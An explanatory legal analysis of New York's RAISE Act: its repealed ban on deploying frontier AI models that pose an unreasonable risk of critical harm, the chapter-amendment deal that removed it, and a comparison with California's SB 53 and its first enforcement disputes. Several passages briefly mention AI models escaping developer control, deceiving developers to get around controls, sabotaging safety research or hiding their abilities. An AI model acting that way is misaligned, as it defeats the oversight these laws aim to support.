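# New York's RAISE Act and its removed ban on deploying AI models that pose an unreasonable risk

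## The RAISE Act and how New York bills become law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The state legislature passed it on June 12, 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. As signed, it barred the largest AI developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or very large financial loss. Hochul signed a second law on March 27, 2026, that rewrote the act based on a California statute and removed that prohibition. Companies must comply with the amended act from January 1, 2027.

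New York enacted a ban on unsafe deployment and repealed it fourteen weeks later. Both steps followed from a single agreement between the governor and the legislature.

### Who the bill regulated, and against what

Democrat Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the State Senate, and Democrat Alex Bores, who holds a master's degree in computer science, sponsored it in the Assembly. BillTrack50's page *NY S06953* lists seventeen Senate sponsors, including two Republicans.

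The passed bill (S6953-B in the Senate and A6453-B in the Assembly) regulated "large developers", meaning companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training such models. Only a handful of companies spend that much. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the abilities of a large one, also counted. Universities doing academic research were exempt.

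The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by serious crimes that a model committed with little or no human involvement. It did not cover a chatbot that gave one person bad medical advice. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) supported the concern about weapons by citing OpenAI's report that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was close to being able to help novices as well.

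### Three kinds of rule

Governments can regulate a product that might hurt people in several ways. A disclosure duty requires the manufacturer to tell the public or the state something about the product but doesn't restrict the product itself. A box of cookies, for example, must list its sugar content, but the baker may use any amount of sugar. Prior approval requires the manufacturer to get official permission before selling the product. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. A substantive standard sets how safe the product or conduct must be. Cars must have seat belts, for example, but no American regulator approves each new model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets the standard and is held responsible later if it doesn't.

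The prohibition was a substantive standard. A developer would not have needed permission to release a model, but the state attorney general could have sued a developer that released one posing an unreasonable risk, for up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The standard was much looser than the seat-belt rule, which specifies what an engineer must install. The prohibition set only a level of risk, and the developer would have had to work out whether a given model exceeded it.

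Most of the bill's other duties concerned documents and reports. A large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, keep records of its tests and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These were the parts the sponsors talked about. In a speech explaining his vote, printed in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), Gounardes said the bill would make companies develop safety plans, and he did not mention a ban on deployment. In a press release the same day, he compared the bill to seat belts and airbags, but listed only published protocols, incident reports and penalties as its requirements.

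Bores had presented the bill in much the same way. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), a review by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, reports that Bores's memo introducing the bill named four things AI laboratories should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. When MultiState's analysts first read the text, they added a fifth, "don't deploy unsafe models". Anyone who relied on the sponsors' summaries would probably have thought the bill was a disclosure law with large fines.

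### The California bill behind the wording

The standard had appeared earlier in California. Miller (2025), in *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval*, reported that the sponsors had modeled the New York bill on a California proposal that the governor there had vetoed the year before. That proposal was SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, which the California legislature passed in August 2024. It applied to models above the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Section 22603(c) of the enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor, forbade a developer to release a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

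New York kept SB 1047's key terms, "unreasonable risk" and "critical harm", but made the sentence shorter. SB 1047 had separate clauses on a developer's own use of a model and on making the model available to others. New York's bill had a single clause on deploying a model, and defined "deploy" to include both.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions, or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict requirements on large models even for basic functions. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted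 any rules to be based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and how they are likely to develop.

None of this was aimed specifically at the "unreasonable risk" clause, but the objection to size thresholds applied almost unchanged to the New York bill. The bill's coverage of distilled models only partly addressed that objection.

Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported that Bores described his proposal as a narrower, simpler version of the vetoed bill, though industry groups still opposed it. The June 3 version, published by the New York State Senate, still required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and protected employees who reported dangers. Both sections were removed from the version that passed nine days later. According to MultiState, Bores said New York's Labor Law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct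 addressed by the employee protections. The revisions left the deployment ban intact.

### From passage to the governor's desk

Both houses must pass a New York bill in the same words, so Gounardes and Bores sponsored identical bills. Each time a sponsor amends a bill, its number gets a new letter, according to the glossary in the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process*. S6953-B, dated June 9, was the second revision of Senate Bill 6953. The state constitution normally requires members to have a bill in its final form for three legislative days before they vote. The legislature was due to adjourn on June 12, so there was hardly any time left for another change.

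The Senate passed the bill without debate on June 12. Its official transcript records 58 votes in favor and one against, by Senator Cooney. The only speech was Gounardes's explanation of his own vote. The Assembly then substituted the Senate bill for Bores's version and passed it the same day, according to Open States' *S 6953*.

Under New York's constitution, the governor has ten days (not counting Sundays) to act on a bill while the legislature is in session and thirty after it has finally adjourned, counted from when the legislature delivers the bill. The legislature usually holds back much of what it passes in June and delivers it in batches until the end of the year. Open States dates the delivery of the RAISE Act to December 9, almost six months after the vote, and Hochul signed it ten days later. In many states, a governor would have had to decide within days or weeks of the vote.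 The delay gave companies time to lobby and the governor's staff time to bargain with the sponsors. It also allowed California to enact a new and milder frontier AI law, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 and which became Hochul's template.

### Signing a text in order to replace it

The governor's formal options are to approve a bill as written or reject all of it, according to *Chapter Amendment vs Veto in New York* on the law blog willstrustsestates.info. The governor cannot edit the bill or attach conditions to a signature, though budget bills are a partial exception.

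The governor and the legislature can get around this with a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first on terms they settled before the governor signed it. Section 42 of the Legislative Law, reproduced in Justia's *2015 New York Laws* (2015), requires the governor to give each approved bill a chapter number in that year's laws. The RAISE Act became chapter 699 of the laws of 2025, according to PRIA's tracking page, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*.

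Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by a group that campaigns for open government in New York, explains the sequence with an invented case. The legislature votes to lower the limit on contributions to candidates for governor from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the bill but would look bad vetoing it, so the governor offers to sign it if the legislature passes another bill in the new year setting the limit at $12,000. The legislature agrees, the governor signs the first bill, and the limit becomes $2,000. A few months later the legislature passes the second bill, the governor signs it, and the limit becomes $12,000.

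The governor, the Assembly and the Senate must all agree to the deal, and they negotiate in private. When the governor signs the first bill, she may add an approval memorandum explaining why. Hochul issued one for the RAISE Act, number 76 of 2025. Reinvent Albany warns that these memoranda usually outline the coming changes but can omit specifics, so the public may not see the exact wording until the second bill appears. The RAISE Act's second bill appeared less than three weeks after the signing. Lawmakers introduced the Assembly version, A9449, on January 6, 2026, the day before the new session opened, and a matching Senate bill, S8828, followed.

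No law requires the legislature to keep its part of the agreement. Reinvent Albany calls the arrangement a handshake, but it knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed. It also knew of no governor who had signed one requested by a predecessor, so a change of governor seems to be the main risk. Hochul was still in office in March 2026, and the RAISE agreement went through.

The first text is the law until the governor signs the second. The prohibition was in New York's General Business Law from December 19, 2025 to March 27, 2026, although everyone concerned expected it to be removed. It may never have been in force, because a statute can become law before it takes effect. The June 3 version of the bill was to take effect ninety days after signature. On that schedule, the prohibition would have taken effect on March 19 and applied for about a week.

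This practice has become common in Albany. The Rockland County Business Journal cites a 2024 analysis that found Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her desk, about twice the rate of her predecessor. Many of these changes are small. The newspaper's example is the Trapped at Work Act, which Hochul also signed in December 2025. An amendment in February 2026 fixed wording that would have accidentally restricted voluntary tuition assistance. But governors can also use the procedure to make substantive changes, and Reinvent Albany observes that it lets them gut a bill without the bad headlines of a veto. The changes to the RAISE Act were substantial. According to MultiState, the compromise replaced much of the legislature's text with language close to California's, while keeping several provisions of its own.

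### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California |
| March 2025 | Bores and Gounardes introduce the RAISE Act |
| June 12, 2025 | Both houses of the New York legislature pass it, with the prohibition |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the passed bill, on the understanding that the legislature will amend it |
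| January 6, 2026 | Lawmakers introduce the chapter amendment |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment, which removes the prohibition |
| January 1, 2027 | The requirements of the amended act begin |

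## What the passed bill prohibited

Section 1421(2) of the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". The prohibition was a single sentence of twenty words in a section titled "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use", a title that gave no indication of a ban. It followed a list of steps developers had to take before deployment and preceded a duty to review the safety protocol every year.

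The bill defined "large developer", "deploy", "frontier model" and "critical harm", and those definitions determined most of what the prohibition covered, but it did not define "unreasonable".

### Who the ban applied to

The ban applied to large developers, which could be individuals, companies or any other nongovernmental organizations. The $100 million spending threshold counted only the computing used in a model's final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. Developers had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost, using average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began.

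A full-size frontier model had to exceed both the computing and cost thresholds, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million would have been exempt. A reader commenting on *rtfb the raise act* (2025), a clause-by-clause review of the bill by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that this gap would get easier to exploit as hardware became cheaper. The gap hardly mattered in June 2025, because Mowshowitz, relying on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, thought that Grok 3 was probably the only existing model above 10^26 operations.

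A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing and the smaller model had abilities similar to the larger one's. A company that only distilled other companies' models would have become a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million on such models.

If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the buyer took over the developer's duties. A bank that only paid for access to a chatbot had no duties under the bill. The ban covered deploying "a frontier model", regardless of who had trained it. Read literally, it would have applied to a large developer that used a competitor's dangerous model.

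The bill covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. It would presumably have covered a model that a California company offered to customers in New York.

### What counted as deploying a model

A developer deployed a model by using it or by making it "foreseeably available" to at least one other party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Selling access to a single customer counted as deployment, as did publishing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs.

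Under the passed bill, a company could deploy a model without releasing it, for example by having it manage the company's investments or maintain its software. This matters because a model that might act on its own could do damage from inside the company before any customer had used it. Mowshowitz, explaining the duties that came before deployment, took "deploy" to mean giving a third party access. The chapter amendment, in the New York State Senate's text, defines "deploy" only as making a model available to others.

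The passed bill made exceptions for training or developing the model, for evaluating it or other frontier models, and for complying with federal or state law. A company could therefore have run a dangerous model in its laboratory to find out how dangerous it was. Whether it could have used the model to write code for its successor is less clear, because the exception for training and development covered only "the frontier model", while the one for evaluation also covered "other frontier models". A developer could have argued that building the next model was part of developing the current one, but the wording suggests otherwise.

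Storing a model did not count as deploying it. The bill's definition of critical harm included harm from a developer's "storage" of a model, which would cover a case where thieves copied the weights from a poorly protected server and used them to build a weapon. But if the developer had never used or released that model, the ban would have applied only if the attorney general could persuade a court that poor security had made the model "foreseeably available" to the thieves. The bill's cybersecurity requirements would not have covered such a model, because a developer had to meet them only before deploying a model.

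The bill also left unclear whether the ban applied only on launch day. Companies continue to use a model and make it available for months or years after launch. If new evidence showed that a released model was more dangerous than its developer had thought, the attorney general could have argued that the developer was still deploying it and had to stop. Stopping would have done little good if other people had already downloaded the weights.

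### What counted as critical harm

A harm above the bill's threshold counted only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or "materially enabled" it. The harm also had to come about through either a listed weapon or a model's own criminal conduct.

Deaths caused by a weapon could count as critical harm even if people were involved at every stage. For example, if a terrorist group relied on a model's help to produce a pathogen that killed 100 people, the deaths could count even though the model had only answered questions.

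Harm from the model's own conduct counted only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and the conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the soliciting or aiding of such a crime. Criminal law usually depends on the defendant's state of mind, and it is doubtful that software has one in the legal sense. The bill avoided this problem by judging the conduct as if a human had committed it.

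These routes left out some serious harms. If hackers directed a model step by step in an attack on a power grid and 500 people died, the deaths would not have counted as critical harm, because the attack involved none of the listed weapons and people were in charge throughout. A fatal explosion caused by an autonomous model's ordinary mistake would also have fallen outside the definition, because the same mistake by a person would not be a crime of the required kind.

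The bill set three additional conditions for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as the terrorists in the weapons example. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. The harm also had to be something that a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced.

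These conditions could have narrowed the ban considerably. A company that releases a model to millions of people can foresee that someone might try to make a weapon with it, but could plausibly deny that such an attempt is a probable result. The condition about prevention could also, oddly, have weakened the ban for the most dangerous models, because a developer could have argued that the harm did not count if no known safeguard would have stopped the misuse. The attorney general's best answer would probably have been that a reasonable safety protocol includes keeping such a model off the market.

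### A theft of $1.2 billion

If someone used a frontier model to steal $1.2 billion from bank accounts, the loss would exceed the $1 billion threshold. It could be the total of thousands of smaller thefts, because the passed bill, unlike the amended act, did not require the damage to come from a single incident. Since the theft involves no weapon, the loss would count as critical harm only if it came about through the model's own conduct.

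In the first version of the story, the thief chooses the banks, tells the model what malicious code to write, checks the code and orders every transfer. The model does a lot of the work, and a human assistant who did the same might well be guilty of aiding the theft. But for a loss to count as "critical harm", the bill also required that the model act with no meaningful human intervention, and here the thief directs every step. The loss therefore falls outside the definition, and would do so even if she had taken $12 billion. The developer would not have broken the ban even if it had fully expected such thefts.

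In the second version, a user tells the model to make as much money as possible and leaves it running. Over the next few weeks, the model finds a flaw in banking software, breaks into accounts and moves the money without asking anyone. The loss may count as critical harm because a person who did this would be guilty of theft, and nobody intervened after the model started.

The developer could still argue that the user's original instruction was a meaningful intervention, since the bill did not define "meaningful". It could also argue that the user inflicted the harm, in which case the attorney general would have to satisfy the additional test for intervening people. Neither argument would help the developer much if it had been running the model for its own business, with no outside user.

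Even if the loss was critical harm, the developer would not necessarily have broken the law. The ban concerned the risk created by deployment, and a theft can occur even when the risk of it was low. A court would have had to decide whether that risk was unreasonable. A developer could also have broken the ban without any theft taking place.

### Creating an unreasonable risk

The word "create" linked the risk to the deployment. A company could have trained and tested a dangerous model without breaking the ban. Releasing the model might have broken it at once, because the attorney general would not have had to wait for deaths or losses.

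The bill did not specify what to compare the risk with, so its text supports opposing arguments about the same release. If another company had already published an equally capable model for anyone to download, a developer could argue that releasing its own model creates almost no additional risk, because people who want dangerous help can already get it. The attorney general could reply that the new model is easier to use or has weaker safeguards, or that the law should judge each release by itself.

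Commentators also disagreed about who would judge the risk. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) described a ban on releasing any model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. The passed bill did not include those words or mention the developer's beliefs, so the ban depended on the risk itself. The added words would have made the ban much weaker, because a developer that sincerely but wrongly believed its model was safe could not have broken it.

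*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, made nearly the opposite claim, that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk. The attorney general would have had influence by choosing which developers to sue. But the bill did not allow the office to write rules about acceptable risk or to ban a model by its own order. It could only bring a civil case, and a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The bill gave the court no list of factors to consider and no probability above which a risk became unlawful.

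### The duties that supported the ban

Section 1421(1)(e) required a large developer to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deployment to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm. This requirement partly overlapped with the ban. Suppose tests show that a model can give useful advice on making nerve agents. The developer trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter and watches for suspicious accounts. If these measures work well, the developer has satisfied both provisions.

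If testers could still get the advice easily and nobody knew how to build better safeguards, the developer could have argued that its safeguards were appropriate because they were the best available. Section 1421(2) would still have barred deployment if the remaining risk was unreasonable, however hard the developer had tried. Even without the ban, a strict court might have reached the same result under the safeguards duty, by holding that safeguards are not appropriate if they fail to prevent an unreasonable risk.

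The safety and security protocol had to describe in detail a procedure for testing whether the model posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", the phrase used in the ban. The procedure also had to test whether changing the model, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software could increase the risk. It had to cover whether the model could escape the control of its developer or user, and whether someone could use it to create another frontier model.

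The bill required developers to "implement" the protocol, which in practice meant running the tests it described, though no separate provision ordered them to do so. Developers then had to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years.

In practice, a developer would have written the protocol, tested the model, kept the results, added safeguards and then decided whether it could lawfully deploy the model. The records would have been important evidence in any later lawsuit. If a company's own tests had shown that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and it had released the model without effective safeguards, it would have struggled to defend the decision. But the bill set no passing score, so even if a model passed its developer's tests, a court could have disagreed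 that deploying it was lawful.

The attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could ask to see the protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. The bill gave them no equivalent right to see the test results, which the attorney general would probably have had to demand during an investigation or a lawsuit. The bill separately prohibited knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in or about the required documents.

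Incident reports would have provided some information after deployment. A developer had to report events such as the theft of a model's weights or a serious failure of its controls if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The report could be very short; Mowshowitz wrote a two-sentence sample saying that someone had gained unauthorized access to a model and that the company was now more worried about future access. Even a report that brief could have prompted the attorney general to ask whether keeping the model in use was still lawful.

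### Penalties and court orders

Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. Penalties depended on the severity of the violation, and breaking the deployment ban carried the same $10 million and $30 million limits as failing to publish a protocol. The bill did not specify how to count violations, so it was unclear whether deploying one dangerous model for a year would have been one violation or many.

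These penalties were small for large developers, which by definition had spent more than $100 million on computing. The maximum fine did not increase with the size of the harm. The bill did not provide compensation for victims or let them sue under it, though it left their rights under other laws, such as negligence law, unchanged. A developer sued by the attorney general could also argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

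An injunction could have required a developer to withdraw a model, or to keep it off the market until the developer had reduced the risk. For a company planning to earn billions of dollars from the model, that threat would have mattered more than a $10 million fine. The attorney general could also have asked for a declaratory judgment, in which a court states whether conduct is lawful without ordering anyone to do anything.

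The ban appears to have been in force for only eight days, which left the attorney general little time to use these powers. The passed bill kept the ninety-day delay of the June 3 version, and the law firm Alston & Bird gives the bill's effective date as March 19, 2026. According to the New York State Senate's text, the chapter amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027 as soon as Hochul signed it.

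### How the text changed before passage

The bill had three official versions, or prints, which Open States dates to March 27, June 3 and June 9, 2025. The ban and the safeguards duty were worded the same in all three, but the definitions and surrounding provisions differed.

| Provision | March 27 (S6953) | June 3 (S6953-A) | June 9 (S6953-B, passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment ban | Yes | Same words | Same words |
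| Human role in a model's crime | "Limited human intervention" | "Limited human intervention" | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Harm inflicted by another person | Counted if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same | Counted only if the developer was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable |
| Minimum cost of a distilled frontier model | None | None | More than $5 million |
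| Maximum penalties under section 1421 | 5% of compute costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special protections for employees | Yes | Yes | No |

The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" human intervention narrowed the ban. If the model in the $1.2 billion theft asked a person to approve the ten largest transfers but planned and carried out everything else, the theft would seem to involve limited human intervention. The loss could then have been critical harm under the March and June 3 prints. Under the final version, the developer could argue that the approvals were meaningful and that the loss was therefore not critical harm.

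The new test for harm by other people was probably just as important. As Gounardes introduced it, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required the attorney general to show only that the developer's activities had made it substantially easier or more likely for someone to cause the harm. A model that saved terrorists several months of work might have met that standard. The final version would also have required the attorney general to show that the attack was a foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's activities, and that reasonable precautions could have prevented or reduced the harm.

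The March version capped penalties at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. The June 3 print replaced these with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, which lowered the maximum for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. A developer that had spent $2 billion, for example, could have faced penalties of $100 million and then $300 million under the March version.

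The final print, dated June 9, also made the law harder to enforce by dropping three provisions from the New York State Senate's June 3 print. The first required protocols to be specific enough for an outsider to check easily whether a developer had followed them. The second allowed courts to hold affiliated companies responsible if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. The third required a company to prepare a protocol before training its first frontier model if that training would make it a large developer.

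The audit requirement and the employee protections have caused the most confusion. Some law-firm alerts list both as requirements of the "original" RAISE Act, but neither was in the bill that passed. The audit requirement's removal was awkwardly timed because, as MultiState noted, California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits in a final report released within days of the vote.

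The state Senate's website may have contributed to the mistake. Several commenters on Mowshowitz's review quoted different versions of the bill to one another, and one found that the site's link for downloading the full text led to the first version instead of the latest.

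## How California's SB 53 governs the release of a model

Wiener wrote SB 53, the California law that New York later copied, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 lets each large developer decide how much risk it will accept. The developer must publish its rules, follow them, and report truthfully. The law does not contain the phrase "unreasonable risk". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

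In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators wrote that the major companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, but that not every developer was reporting enough to protect the public. They wanted the law to "create more transparency". They added that safety would partly depend on developers taking due care in proportion to the risks, but they did not make due care a legal duty.

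### From the framework to the release

Suppose a company with $3 billion in annual revenue has spent $400 million on computing to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer under SB 53, because it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It would also have been a large developer under New York's passed bill. But a start-up that had spent billions of dollars on training and had little revenue would have only light duties in California, while the passed bill would have applied to it in full.

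The company must first publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics and requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each one. The topics include testing models for dangerous abilities, reducing the risks, using outside evaluators, protecting unreleased models from theft and responding to incidents. The company must also describe its approach to national and international standards, but it doesn't have to adopt any particular standard.

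The most important topic is the company's own thresholds for identifying models that could pose a catastrophic risk. For example, the company might set a threshold for biological weapons that a model crosses if, in tests, it gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The framework could allow the company to release such a model as long as the model's safeguards block at least 90% of the harmful requests that testers try. The company would choose that figure itself, and could choose 99% or 60% instead.

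Next, the company tests the model. SB 53 requires the company to explain in its framework how it assesses its models, and to follow that framework. The law does not separately require any particular test before release. In this example, the model crosses the biological threshold, and the safeguards block 92% of harmful requests.

The framework must also explain how the company reviews its test results and the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model. The statute doesn't define "adequacy" or require anyone outside the company to agree that the safeguards are good enough. Here 92% is above the company's minimum, so its managers approve the release.

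The company then publishes a transparency report, which includes routine details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put this in a system card, the technical report that AI companies often publish with a new model. It may remove trade secrets and some other sensitive information, but it must explain the removals where it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

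A company can publish the report when it releases the model, so state officials may learn the test results at the same time as customers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months. SB 53 does not give state officials, including that office, the power to delay or block a release.

### Four ways to break the law

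The simplest violation is failing to publish a required document. A large frontier developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework or releases a new model without a transparency report.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for a company's framework, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The group probably went slightly too far in claiming that a company could announce that it did essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thought them unimportant. The statute defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a refusal to do any of those things isn't a framework. But a company could easily avoid that problem by adopting a few weak protocols.

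A developer can also break the law by not following its own framework. If the safeguards in the example had blocked only 85% of harmful requests, releasing the model would have been a violation. The company could instead have lowered its minimum to 80% before the release. SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require the justification to be good. It is also unclear whether the statute lets a company rely on a change before publishing it. The attorney general could argue that the version on the company's website is binding until the company replaces it.

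The third violation is a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For a large frontier developer, the rule also covers statements about whether it is following its framework. If the company in the example claimed that its safeguards blocked 99% of harmful requests, it would probably break this rule. It would not break the rule if an honest and understandable mistake in its testing software led it to publish a wrong figure, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A California State Assembly analysis lists that exception among the bill's late amendments.

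Finally, a developer can violate SB 53 by failing to report a critical safety incident. It normally has 15 days to report after discovering one, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. According to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

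The maximum penalty for any of these violations is $1 million, which legislators cut from $10 million in the same late amendments. The current maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer. The limit applies to each violation, so several violations could cost more. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish basic transparency reports, avoid false statements and report incidents, but the penalty section names only large frontier developers.

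Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. SB 53, unlike the passed bill, doesn't mention injunctions against developers that break its safety and disclosure rules. The attorney general might be able to get one under California's unfair competition law, which allows courts to stop unlawful business practices.

### A dangerous model released honestly

The safeguards of the model described earlier block 92% of harmful requests, but during testing, users who kept rephrasing their questions still got useful instructions. In its transparency report, the company admits that a determined novice could probably use the model to make a pathogen capable of killing thousands of people, but says it is releasing the model anyway because the safeguards meet the standard in its framework.

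The company has complied with SB 53 because it published a framework, followed it and told the truth about the danger. The attorney general couldn't fine it under SB 53 for accepting too much risk, because the law sets no limit on risk. If terrorists later used the model to kill 200 people, the company would have to report the attack, but the deaths would not make the release a violation. Victims might still be able to sue for negligence, since SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

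Under the passed bill, the attorney general could have sued at once, and the company's own admission would have been strong evidence that the risk was unreasonable. The company's compliance with its own 90% rule would not have settled whether the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could also have challenged the rule itself, because the New York State Senate's text required a safety and security protocol to describe "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm".

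The company might still have won by arguing that a mass poisoning was not a "probable consequence" of the release, or that people could get the same help elsewhere. SB 53, unlike the passed bill, has a rule that covers part of the second argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so a developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

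### A safe model released in breach of a promise

Suppose another company of the same size promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for 30 days before release. Its latest model is bad at biology and mediocre at hacking. After ten days the laboratory has found nothing worrying, and a competitor is about to launch a similar product. The company stops the tests and releases the model.

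This company has broken SB 53 because it failed to comply with its own framework, even though its model is reasonably safe. It could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If it also claimed in its transparency report that the laboratory had completed all 30 days of testing, the false claim would be a second violation.

The release would not have broken New York's prohibition, because the risk was low. But the company might have broken its separate duty under the passed bill to implement its own safety and security protocol, if a court decided that cutting the tests short was a failure to implement it. SB 53 is clearer, because it requires a developer to "comply with" its framework as well as implement it.

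The company could have avoided the violation by never promising 30 days of testing. A developer that makes detailed commitments gives the attorney general more to enforce than one that makes vague commitments, even if the first developer's models are safer. The passed bill would have reduced this advantage of making vague commitments, because its ban applied regardless of what a developer had promised.

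The two laws also differ in their details, and the passed bill was not stricter on every point:

| | SB 53 | New York's passed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages |
| Limit on remaining risk | Whatever the developer sets in its framework | No unreasonable risk of critical harm |
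| Public report on each new model | Yes | No, though the developer had to keep its test records |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Injunction mentioned for violations of the safety duties | No | Yes |

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but it is hard to tell how many companies have published or revised a framework since then. Developers put their frameworks on their own websites, and the statute doesn't require the state to keep a list of them. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual reports on safety incidents in 2027, but these will combine the data and leave out names. Most of what the public knows about compliance in 2026 comes from a watchdog group, journalists and a lawsuit against OpenAI.

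The first public dispute began in February, just after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required for such models. Those safeguards were supposed to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

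OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before the release.

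The watchdog seems to have the better argument about timing. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it before releasing the model, but it explained its reading in the safety report it released with the model. A court might still accept OpenAI's reading of the original wording, so this doesn't prove a violation. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

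Under the passed bill, the case would not have depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework. But how independently the model acted would still have mattered, because the bill did not count damage from hacking that people directed step by step.

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If this is true, OpenAI may have broken both its framework and the rules on transparency reports.

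### The attack on Hugging Face

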